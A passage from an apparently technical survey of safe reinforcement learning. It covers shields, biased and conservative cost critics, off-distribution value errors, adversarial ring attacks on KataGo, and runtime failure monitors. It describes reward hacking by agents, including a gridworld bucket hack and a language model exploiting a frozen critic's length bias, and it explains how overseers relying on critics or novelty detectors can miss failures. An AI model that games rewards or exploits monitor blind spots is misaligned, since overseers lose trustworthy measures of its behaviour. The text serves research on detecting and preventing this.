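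ProSh did far better in experiments than this worst case. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms on six simulated control tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two tasks where the agent had to keep to a speed limit, and after the first few steps on two where it had to circle inside a boundary. The other two tasks required the agent to reach goals among hazards. On one of these, they count ProSh as unsafe even though its average cost was below the limit. Only one of the other algorithms, PPO-Saute, was consistently safe, and it got very little reward on the goal tasks. ProSh's optimality proof covers only environments without randomness, so it doesn't apply to the delivery robot, even though the shield finds the best policy there.

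### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action looks safe. Accelerating towards a green light may look safe, for example, but the car may be unable to stop when the light changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies shielding to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction.

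They start from a set of logical rules that gives the probability that a single action is safe, written P(safe | s, a). For example, an action is unsafe if it moves the car into a square with a pedestrian. A critic then learns the probability that every step of an option o will be safe, by bootstrapping towards

P(safe | s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′, o)]

where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in the next state and P̂ is the critic's own estimate. If the option ends, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, the target multiplies that by the estimated safety of the rest.

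The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This nearly eliminates options that are almost certain to fail but does little about moderate risks. If the delivery robot were equally likely to take either route, safety estimates of 0.90 for the short route and 0.99 for the long one would lower the short route's probability only from 50% to 47.6%. If the robot always took the short route, the shield would not change its behavior.

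Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town. On a large map, the agent had to take a long detour around a military zone and around pedestrians during school hours. A critic trained online, alongside the policy, cut total violations by 87% compared with the same kind of agent without a shield, and by 83% compared with an agent that used a Lagrangian penalty, the only two baselines that consistently solved the task. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero.

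On a smaller map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action. The online critic produced 75% fewer violations there than a shield that applied the same rules one action at a time, and the pre-trained critic produced 98% fewer. This is good evidence that the critic adds foresight to the rules. But the rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, and Ascari and colleagues supplied the options themselves.

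The option shield, unlike the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, needs no estimates of the transition probabilities, but it has no comparable guarantee. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates would converge to the correct option safety, but their proof doesn't bound the error of a neural network during training, when the online shield is already in use.

### What an override teaches the agent

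Suppose the delivery robot proposes the short route, but a post-shield sends it the long way. The robot arrives safely and earns a reward of 7. The training data can record this result under either the short route the robot proposed or the long route it took.

Recording it under the proposed action would corrupt the safety critic. The critic would learn that the short route leads to a fall only 1% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate after n overrides would be, on average,

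0.01 + 0.09 × 0.9ⁿ

This drops below 0.05 at the eighth override, so the shield's own correct overrides cause it to start allowing the short route.

A critic that supplies a shield's risk estimates should therefore learn from executed actions. However, the robot gets no new data about actions that the shield always blocks. If the critic overestimates an action's risk and the shield blocks it, the mistake can persist indefinitely, whereas the shield allows actions whose risk is underestimated, and the resulting failures correct the estimate.

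An engineer can treat the shield as part of the environment, so that when the actor proposes the short route, the result is a safe trip and a reward of 7. The resulting values are correct for the robot and shield together, but they don't predict what would happen without the shield. The actor may also keep proposing dangerous actions, since the shield removes their consequences.

Pranger and Könighofer note that a post-shield, which corrects actions after the agent has chosen them, can bias the learning signal. A pre-shield avoids this because the agent chooses only from allowed actions, so the action it chooses is the one executed. But a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can exclude actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm.

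For robots with continuous movements, Ju and colleagues record each action both as the policy proposed it and as the shield adjusted it. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next half second. If the predicted safety is too low, the shield makes the smallest adjustment that it calculates will meet the safety condition, and it relaxes that condition where the critic is uncertain. During training, an extra penalty grows with the squared distance between the policy's preferred movement and the adjusted one. The policy learns to propose safe movements itself, so the shield intervenes less.

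In simulation, their robot completed more runs than either an unshielded PPO agent or one with a different learned shield. The tests included noisy actions, shoves and uneven ground that the robot had not encountered in training. The main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Lengthening the critic's horizon from half a second to a full second tended to worsen performance, because long-range predictions were harder to learn and the shield became too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues found that long horizons were essential for catching delayed risks, but their shield calculates risk from an estimated model and doesn't have to learn long-range predictions directly.

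### Blocking experience instead of actions

A similar check can control which experiences an agent learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent earns more training reward while doing worse at what its designers intended. The agent uses its current value estimates to decide whether to learn from a new experience.

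The method first trains the agent, including a model that predicts rewards, on data that contains no hacking. After that, it compares the reward from each new step with the model's prediction. If they agree closely, the step goes into the training data. If they don't, the method makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one with the new step and one without it. It then runs both copies forward and scores each by adding the predicted rewards over n steps to the current critic's value for the final state:

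score = Σ γᵗ · R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Here R̂ is the reward model. Both R̂ and Q stay fixed during the comparison, so the new reward can't affect how it is evaluated. The agent keeps the step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the copy that didn't.

In one test gridworld, the agent is supposed to move a box up, and it normally earns 1 for moving the box up and loses 1 for moving it down. A faulty square near the bottom gives a reward of 5, which the agent can collect repeatedly by continuing to move the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward starts moving the box down. The fixed estimates don't include the faulty reward, so they give this copy a lower score, and the agent discards the experience. In another version, collecting the 5 doesn't interfere with moving the box up, and the agent accepts the reward, which shows that the gate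 doesn't reject everything unexpected.

As with ProSh, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the scores of both copies are within ε of their true intended returns, accepting a step lowers the intended return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. This bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still accumulate over many accepted steps.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. The robot tasks included a hidden button that gave a bonus of 50 and simulated sensor faults that gave rewards under certain conditions. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards. In all seven environments, agents with the gate performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, they also did much better than agents that stopped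 learning after the initial training, so the gate did more than preserve the starting policy.

These results depend on substantial help from the designers. For the gridworlds, they had to build a version of each environment without the opportunity for hacking. The robots could learn from random behaviour because it rarely triggered the faults. The main tests also used the environment's true dynamics to run the copies forward. The gate doesn't examine a step whose reward matches the prediction, so it would miss a hack whose reward the model already predicts.

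One of the gridworlds closely resembles the case of the cleaning robot with the covered camera. The agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The gate prevented this hack only in runs whose model tracked the tomatoes' true condition. Without that information, the critic could not distinguish watered tomatoes from tomatoes that only looked watered from inside the bucket.

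## How optimisation makes value estimates too hopeful

ProSh's guarantee weakens in proportion to the backup critic's largest error, whether that error is an overestimate or an underestimate. In practice, an agent that chooses actions by their estimated values will sometimes choose one because an error makes it look better than it is. The estimates it acts on therefore tend to be too high for reward and too low for cost.

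### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose the delivery robot can pass the staircase on the left or on the right, and either way has a true cost of 0.10. The cost critic is noisy. It estimates each way at 0.05 or 0.15, independently and with equal chance, so each estimate is correct on average. The robot takes the way with the lower estimate. At least one of the two estimates is 0.05 in three cases out of four, so the lower one averages

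0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.075

The robot still faces a cost of 0.10 whichever way it goes. With rewards, the same effect makes the estimate too high instead of too low. If two actions are each worth 10 and the critic estimates each at 9 or 11, the higher estimate averages 10.5.

This holds for any noise that averages zero. If Q̂ᶜ is the estimated cost and Qᶜ the true one, then

E[min Q̂ᶜ(s, a)] ≤ min Qᶜ(s, a)

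where both minimums are over the available actions. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the action that is truly cheapest, and that estimate is correct on average. The same argument shows that the highest of several noisy reward estimates is, on average, at least as high as the best true value.

The bias grows with the number of similar options. With ten equally risky ways past the stairs, the lowest estimate would almost always be 0.05. The bias disappears when one option is so much better that the noise can't change the choice. If the right-hand way had a true cost of 0.30 and the same noise, the robot would always go left, and the estimate it acted on would average 0.10.

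Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier steps. When Q-learning minimises cost, it trains each estimate towards

c + γ min Q̂ᶜ(s′, a′)

so a minimum that is too low becomes the target for the step before. Suppose the robot makes three such choices in a row, without discounting, and only the last one leads past the stairs. The lower estimate at the last choice averages 0.075. Both estimates at the second choice then centre on 0.075, and if they have fresh errors of ±0.05, the lower one averages 0.05. At the first choice it averages 0.025, a quarter of the true cost. A real critic averages out some of its noise over many updates, so its bias would usually build up more slowly.

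Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem for reward estimates in 1993. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second does not tend to repeat the error that led to the choice, and its estimate in the staircase example averages 0.10.

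The remedy works less well in actor-critic methods. The policy changes slowly, so the current estimates stay close to those of the older copy that supplies the targets, and the two share many of their errors. The TD3 algorithm (2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their reward estimates. For cost, the rule must be reversed to use the higher estimate. If the robot had two independent cost critics and applied this rule to each of the two ways past the stairs, the estimate for whichever way looked safer would average 0.106, slightly on the safe side. If the critics shared all their errors, the average would stay at 0.075. Using the lower cost estimate from independent critics, as TD3 does for reward, would reduce the average to 0.056.

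### Measurements on cost critics

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) tested whether cost critics underestimate costs in two methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian is a version of the Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to how quickly costs are rising. At intervals during training, the paper compared the critic's estimates for various states with the true values, calculated by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. The critics in both methods consistently and substantially underestimated cost in the environments tested.

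Gao and colleagues argue that policy updates in an actor-critic method have a similar effect to taking a minimum over actions, even though the method doesn't do so explicitly. When the agent is over budget, each update moves probability towards actions with low estimated costs, including those whose estimates are low by mistake. Their proof, adapted from one for TD3, covers small updates and assumes that the critic doesn't already overestimate costs, on average, for the actions that the true costs would favour. A Lagrangian agent relies on a reward critic and a cost critic, so errors in the two estimates can draw it towards the same action.

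The measurements are good evidence of underestimation but don't isolate its cause. A critic would also underestimate costs if it lagged behind a policy whose costs were rising, and costs often rise early in training as an agent becomes more capable. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) also attributes constraint violations to underestimated costs, in methods that reuse data from earlier policies.

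Gao and colleagues' correction, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent visited in the previous round of training. It compares each new state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost that increases with the similarity. The critic's target becomes

c + βcᴵ + γQ̂ᶜ(s′, a′)

where cᴵ is the extra cost and β its weight. The algorithm raises β when the critic's estimates are below the costs of sampled episodes and lowers it when they are above. It also shrinks β over time, so that the extra cost eventually disappears and the critic can converge to the true values.

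Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six training runs for each method and a cost limit of 25. Without the correction, CPO exceeded the cost limit on a car-navigation task, and PID Lagrangian exceeded it on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot. With the correction, costs stayed below the limit throughout training on the running tasks, and violations fell substantially on the navigation tasks. Rewards generally matched or exceeded those of the other methods. The gap between estimated and true costs also shrank to nearly zero. The paper presents these results as training curves, without a table of how far each method exceeded the limit.

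Twin cost critics, with the higher estimate as the target, reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but didn't remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remainder to errors that the two networks share. They also replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants reduced reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. This is plausible because a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, which gives the agent little help in telling them apart. The memory distinguishes them only for hazards that resemble ones the agent has already encountered.

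### What the error does to a budget

In the ProSh example, an estimate of 0.05 for the short route let the robot take it on 75% of runs. The true expected cost of this mixture of routes was 0.0775, but the critic's forecast was 0.04, which equals the budget. An overseer who monitors only the forecast will therefore see an agent that never exceeds its limit.

The error would eventually show up in the record of falls. Over 100 deliveries, the overseer would expect 4 falls and the robot would have about 8, which could still be bad luck. Over 1,000 deliveries, the overseer would expect 40 falls and the robot would have about 78, which would be hard to explain by chance.

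Testing the critic beforehand could reveal the error sooner, but the test has to use the actions that the agent prefers. In the example with two ways past the stairs, the critic's average error is zero over all estimates but −0.025 on the estimates that determine the robot's choice. An overseer who checks the critic on randomly chosen actions could therefore conclude that it is unbiased. Someone also has to repeat the test as the policy changes.

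Gao and colleagues note that overestimated costs spread less than underestimated ones, because the policy avoids actions with high estimated costs. This is one reason to prefer a critic that errs towards overestimating costs.

### Deliberate pessimism

Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. These agents can't find out that an estimate is too high by trying the action. The method adds a term to the critic's training objective that lowers the reward estimates of actions the policy would take and raises those of actions in the data. This is meant to keep the policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value.

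Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reverse the sign to make a safety critic overestimate the chance of failure. Their critic minimises

½E[(Q̂ᶜ(s, a) − target)²] + α(E_data[Q̂ᶜ(s, a)] − E_policy[Q̂ᶜ(s, a)])

The first part is the ordinary bootstrapping error. The second part rewards high risk estimates for the policy's actions and low ones for recorded actions, and α sets its strength. For a critic that stores its estimates in a table, the best-fitting estimate is

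Q̂ᶜ(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/p(a|s) − 1)

where p(a|s) is the share of the recorded data from state s in which the agent took action a. Suppose the delivery robot took the short route in 20% of its recorded runs, its current policy takes that route half the time, and α is 0.02. An erroneous target of 0.05 for the short route then becomes an estimate of 0.08, while the long route's estimate drops from 0.01 to 0.0025. A budget of 0.04 would allow the short route on about 48% of runs instead of 75%, at a true cost of 0.054.

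The robot is safer but still over budget, and correcting the whole error would require a larger α. An engineer who doesn't know the error can't calculate the right α. The correction also depends on how the policy differs from the data. If the policy takes each action exactly as often as that action appears in the data, the ratio is 1 and the estimates don't change, even if they are too low.

The agent uses the critic to filter actions while it explores. It draws an action from its policy and discards it if the estimated risk is above a threshold, which falls as the failure rate in the previous round approaches the limit. It makes up to 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest estimate. This reintroduces the selection problem. If an action with a true risk of 0.10 is equally likely to be estimated at 0.05 or 0.15, it passes a threshold of 0.05 half the time. Among ten such actions with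 independent errors, at least one passes 99.9% of the time. The effect should be smaller in practice because similar actions usually have similar errors, but the critic must still be pessimistic enough to offset it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of failure that resembles CPO's. Their bound includes an allowance for sampling error and subtracts Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. With γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. If the critic underestimates the cost advantage on average, Δ is negative and the bound rises, allowing a higher chance of failure.

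In tests on simulated navigation, a block-pushing robot arm and a four-legged walking robot, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. Stricter limits reduced failures further but slowed learning. Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

Pessimism can also make a critic less useful for training. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics often inflate cost estimates or flatten the differences between them. Suppose a conservative critic estimates the cost of the short route at 0.60 and the long route at 0.58, instead of 0.10 and 0.01. Both estimates are cautious, but the difference between them has shrunk from 0.09 to 0.02, so training pushes the policy much less strongly towards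 the long route. If the penalty for cost is also high, the agent may stop improving.

The alternative method makes the critic more conservative where it is uncertain, and doubles this effect where the predicted cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how much a small change to a training example would change the critic. After each update, it also moves the critic's most uncertain estimates towards its estimates for similar cases where it is less uncertain.

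These are some of their results from two tasks in which a simulated car has to avoid hazards:

| Measure | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-based critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the slope of the cost estimates, goal task | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, goal task | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Reward, button task | 2.48 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
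| Cost, button task (limit 5) | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |

The policy uses the critic's slope to determine which way to change an action to reduce its cost, and the conservative critic's slope was by far the least accurate. That critic still separated safe from unsafe areas best, which may matter more to an overseer who only wants to block actions. Pessimistic estimates also don't guarantee cautious behaviour. Agents with the conservative critic had higher average costs than agents with the standard critic on four of the six tasks, though one difference was negligible and the results varied widely.

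Bethell and colleagues say that their critic reduces violations by about 40%. Their example of a reduction nearly that large compares an agent using the critic with one that has no safety critic. The agent using the critic still had an average cost above the limit on four of the six tasks, though only slightly on one.

All these corrections make the estimate harder to interpret. An overseer who sees 0.08 from a conservative critic can't tell how much of it is risk and how much is deliberate bias. One solution would be to train a second critic without the bias, use it only for forecasts, and check it against recorded costs.

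### A frozen critic as the only reward

The errors matter most when training gives the agent no other information about success. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic's value as the only reward when training a 4-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained the model with PPO for 800 steps, using a verifier, which is a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the critic learned to estimate the probability of success. It was trained on 563,200 attempts with verified results. The researchers then froze the critic and continued training the model from its state at step 700, without the verifier.

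The frozen critic ranked recorded attempts well. It gave a correct attempt a higher value than an incorrect one about 96% of the time when the pair came from the whole collection, and 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. The first figure is higher because the critic can partly rely on differences in problem difficulty. The critic was also biased towards short answers, and tended to give longer attempts lower values even when the problem and result were the same.

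This bias did little harm to the ranking, but the model learned to exploit it during training. In an early run that used the raw value as the reward, the model shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The critic's average value was 0.19 above the true success rate at the start and 0.70 above it later. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen 17 percentage points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. That run used an earlier model and critic, but the final model also shortened its answers by 35% in 87 steps when trained with the final critic.

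Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the effect of length, calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers to preserve the real link between length and correctness. With the strongest version of this correction, accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, reached 29.2%, compared with 21.2% for the starting model and a peak of 25.0% for a model trained with the verifier. But accuracy ended at 16.2%. The model's answers had grown until almost all hit the length limit, and by step 250 it was stating its answer an average of 68 times per attempt, up from about 2.

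An overseer could easily have missed this decline. On the training problems, the average raw value stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout the run. The critic's ability to rank attempts fell only from 0.968 to 0.932. The clearest signs were the repeated answers and the falling accuracy on held-out problems.

In the version that Li and colleagues recommend, an attempt earns 1 if its corrected value is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model gains nothing by raising a value that already passes. They set the threshold using 512 verified attempts, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of them. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, answer lengths stayed within 13% of their starting value and accuracy didn't collapse. After 300 steps, one of these models averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for a model trained with the verifier and 40.0% for the starting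 model. Training with the verifier added less than two points, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the critic would replace the verifier over a longer run.

The critic's ranking did not get significantly worse in these pass-or-fail runs, but the threshold became steadily less reliable. The share of attempts that passed exceeded the true success rate by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points at step 300. The true success rate on training problems rose by only one or two points over the same period, so most of the apparent improvement came from wrong answers that the critic accepted. When the verifier supplied the reward for a random half of the attempts, the final gap was 2.6 points on the half that the critic judged. Checking only some attempts against real outcomes can therefore limit the drift.

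The value was much less reliable when Li and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which left more than 99% of attempts unfinished. Only 21% of the attempts the critic rated above the threshold were correct. Training on the raw value under this limit raised the success rate on training problems from 5.5% to 19.3%, but lowered accuracy on held-out problems, where the model had room for full answers, from 49.1% to 39.1%. The critic's average value was already about 0.4 too high at the first step, before the model could exploit it, because the critic had learned from attempts that were mostly much longer.

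## Value estimates in situations unlike the training data

The bias that comes from choosing among noisy estimates shrinks as more data reduces the noise. Missing data causes a different error, which occurs even without choosing among estimates. For example, Li and colleagues' frozen critic overrated shortened answers from the first training step.

Suppose the delivery robot has only ever passed the stairs on a dry floor, where its cost critic correctly estimates the risk at 0.10. Then the floor gets wet, which raises the true risk to 0.40, and the short route past the stairs is the only one open. If the floor's appearance never mattered in training, the critic may still output 0.10. Thousands more dry trips wouldn't correct this error, and the overseer would see the same number as on any other day.

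The wet floor is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the situations in the training data. A critic can also lack data about an action, or its estimates can be out of date because the policy has changed.

### Actions missing from the data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records. They use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data don't contain. The error enters through the bootstrapping target

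r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The next state s′ comes from the records, but the current policy chooses the action π(s′), and the records may contain nothing like it. An error in the value estimate for that action then spreads to the estimate for the recorded action before it, even if π is fixed and there is no maximisation. The error can go in either direction, but it becomes a persistent overestimate once the agent also favours actions with high estimates.

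Suppose a new delivery robot learns only from the records of an older one that always took a long route worth 7. Neither robot has crossed the loading bay, which is worth only 2, but the new robot's critic happens to estimate its value at 9, so the new policy crosses the bay. The robot would soon correct this estimate if it kept learning on the job, but it can't do so from the records alone. An overseer could reject an estimate of 12, because no delivery earns more than 10, but that check would not catch an estimate of 9.

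Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose actor learns to output the action with the highest Q-value. They gave the learner three kinds of data, each with a million steps:

- the full training history of another agent that explored widely
- a growing record shared with another agent, which trained alongside the learner and chose all the actions
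- the runs of a fully trained expert

Each time, the learner did much worse than the agent that had chosen the actions, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The shared record is the clearest evidence because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the acting agent's estimates stayed stable. When the acting agent's critic overrated an action, the agent was likely to try it and record the worse-than-expected result. The learner's critic overrated actions that neither agent tried, so the record held no results to correct it.

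Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), considers only actions that resemble the recorded ones. One network proposes such actions, a second adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ also trains two critics and combines their estimates in the target:

w · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − w) · max(Q₁, Q₂)

With a weight of w = 0.75 on the lower estimate, estimates of 6.9 and 7.1 combine to 6.95, while estimates of 4 and 12 combine to 6. Disagreement between the estimates therefore lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar action.

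BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that had collected the data in every test, and its value estimates were stable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games, where the best-performing algorithms also had stable estimates. Conservative Q-learning later addressed the same problem by lowering the value estimates of actions that were not in the data. Either method gives an overseer a more cautious estimate, but the overseer still doesn't know the loading bay's actual value.

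### States the agent has not visited

Lan and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar states in relay-race experiments, where one agent takes over from another. Humanoid agents trained with PPO failed on 3.9% of states from their own runs and on 81.6% of states from other PPO agents. A plot of the states that six agents visited showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent balanced by holding its upper body in its own posture, so an agent that took over had to correct the posture first. Agents trained with SA-PPO, a method for withstanding disturbed observations, still failed on 77% of the states from one another's runs.

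The SAC agents' Q-values were lower on average before a failure, but the level that indicated danger depended on where the states came from. On Humanoid states from TD3 agents, the Q-values averaged 145 when the SAC agent went on to fail, which was higher than the average of 140 on states from SA-PPO agents when it went on to pass. An overseer who set an alarm threshold using one group of states would have to set it again for the other.

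Besides undervaluing unfamiliar states that the agent can handle, critics can overvalue ones in which it is about to fail.

### Estimates for a policy that has changed

Suppose an earlier, slower version of the delivery robot fell on 2% of its trips past the stairs, and training for speed has since raised the risk to 10%. A cost critic that still outputs 0.02 is correct for the old policy but not for the current one. The stairs and the route have not changed, so a detector for unusual situations would not flag them, and several critics trained on the old trips would all output 0.02.

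The method affects how quickly further training corrects the estimate. A Monte Carlo critic fitted to 900 slow trips with a value of 0.02 and 100 fast ones with a value of 0.10 would output 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. A bootstrapped critic can make better use of old records because its target uses the current policy's next action. But if the slow trips contain no fast movements, the critic has to extrapolate to them.

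Fujimoto and colleagues describe another problem, which they call training mismatch. Training weights each situation by how often it appears in the data, so the critic may be least accurate in the situations that the new policy visits most. Their experiments don't separate errors caused by this mismatch from errors caused by missing actions.

An overseer can look for outdated estimates by recording which version of the policy each critic was trained on and comparing each critic's predictions with new outcomes.

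### What KataGo's value estimate read before it lost

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its neural network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the probability of winning. A search uses both to examine possible continuations. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing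 the group.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated probability of winning was above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games, it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. An alarm based on this estimate would have come too late to save the ring.

The policy and value heads share a network and learned from the same self-play games, so a gap in those games can cause both the bad moves and the false confidence. A monitor trained on an agent's experience may likewise fail in the same situations as the agent. The attacker's value network had been trained on many games with rings, and its predictions were less confident and changed more slowly. It belonged to a much weaker player, so a second critic may not need to be stronger than the agent to be useful, as long as it has learned from different experience.

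More search made KataGo's estimates more accurate in the decisive positions, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The search uses the same value network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it isn't an independent check on the network's estimates.

### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website accompanying the research, a network from May 2023 playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision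 transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more such positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
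| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI. The attackers differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

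Every defence trained on attacks worked well against those attacks, and the defended programs were harder to beat when they searched more. But new attackers succeeded with a fraction of the defender's computing, 6% for the gift attack and under 5% for the separately trained ring attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network isn't the cause. They suspect self-play, in which the program only meets opponents that choose moves exactly as it does.

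### Disagreement among critics

A group of critics might show that an estimate is unreliable even if a single critic can't. An engineer trains several critics from different random starting weights or on different parts of the data. Their estimates should be similar where data is plentiful, because the data determines the answer, and differ where each critic has to extrapolate. Critics that output 6.8, 7.0 and 7.1 for the long route might output 9, 3 and 5 for the loading bay.

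This fails when the critics extrapolate in the same way. Even many critics trained on the CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall could all learn to value the wall. The Go experiments give direct evidence that different programs can share a weakness. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. These rates are low, but the attacker played as if it were still facing KataGo. A human expert who learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help, even though each program searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players used the strategy against several more programs. Agreement between such programs would have been poor evidence that a ring was safe.

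Disagreement among critics is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but their agreement is a weaker reason to trust one, particularly when they share training data.

### Novelty detection

A novelty detector measures how unusual the situation is, without using the value estimate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them serves as the novelty score.

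Both networks receive the observation after the robot policy's own image encoder has processed it. This makes the detector easy to train from a few runs, but the detector can miss the same things the policy misses. If the encoder discards the shine of a wet floor, for example, the detector can't respond to it. In CoinRun, novelty detection did only about as well as asking for help at random.

Unusual situations are often harmless. Across five robot tasks, an older detector that measures distance from familiar observations flagged 76% of successful runs. Random network distillation alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag) of 0.67. Requiring erratic actions as well as unfamiliar observations raised this to 0.78. The robots had learned by imitation and had no critics, so these figures indicate how well novelty predicts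 task failure rather than errors in value estimates.

### Calibrated thresholds and their assumption

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose an overseer records the highest novelty score in each of 50 successful runs and wants at most 10% false alarms. The overseer sets the threshold at the 46th lowest score. If the next successful run is exchangeable with these 50, meaning that every ordering of the 51 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. With only ten runs, the number available for each real-robot task in the study, the lowest rate this method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

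The study set target rates between 1% and 10% and averaged the results:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signals | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals | Simpler, varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

Even the conformal thresholds with both signals exceeded the highest target rate of 10%. This is probably because the tests included objects, targets and starting positions that differed from those in the calibration runs, so the two sets of runs weren't exchangeable. The guarantee also requires separate data for training the novelty detector and for calibration, but the study used the same runs for both.

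The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A similar guarantee for those would require recorded failures that are exchangeable with future ones, and the method is designed to work without failure data.

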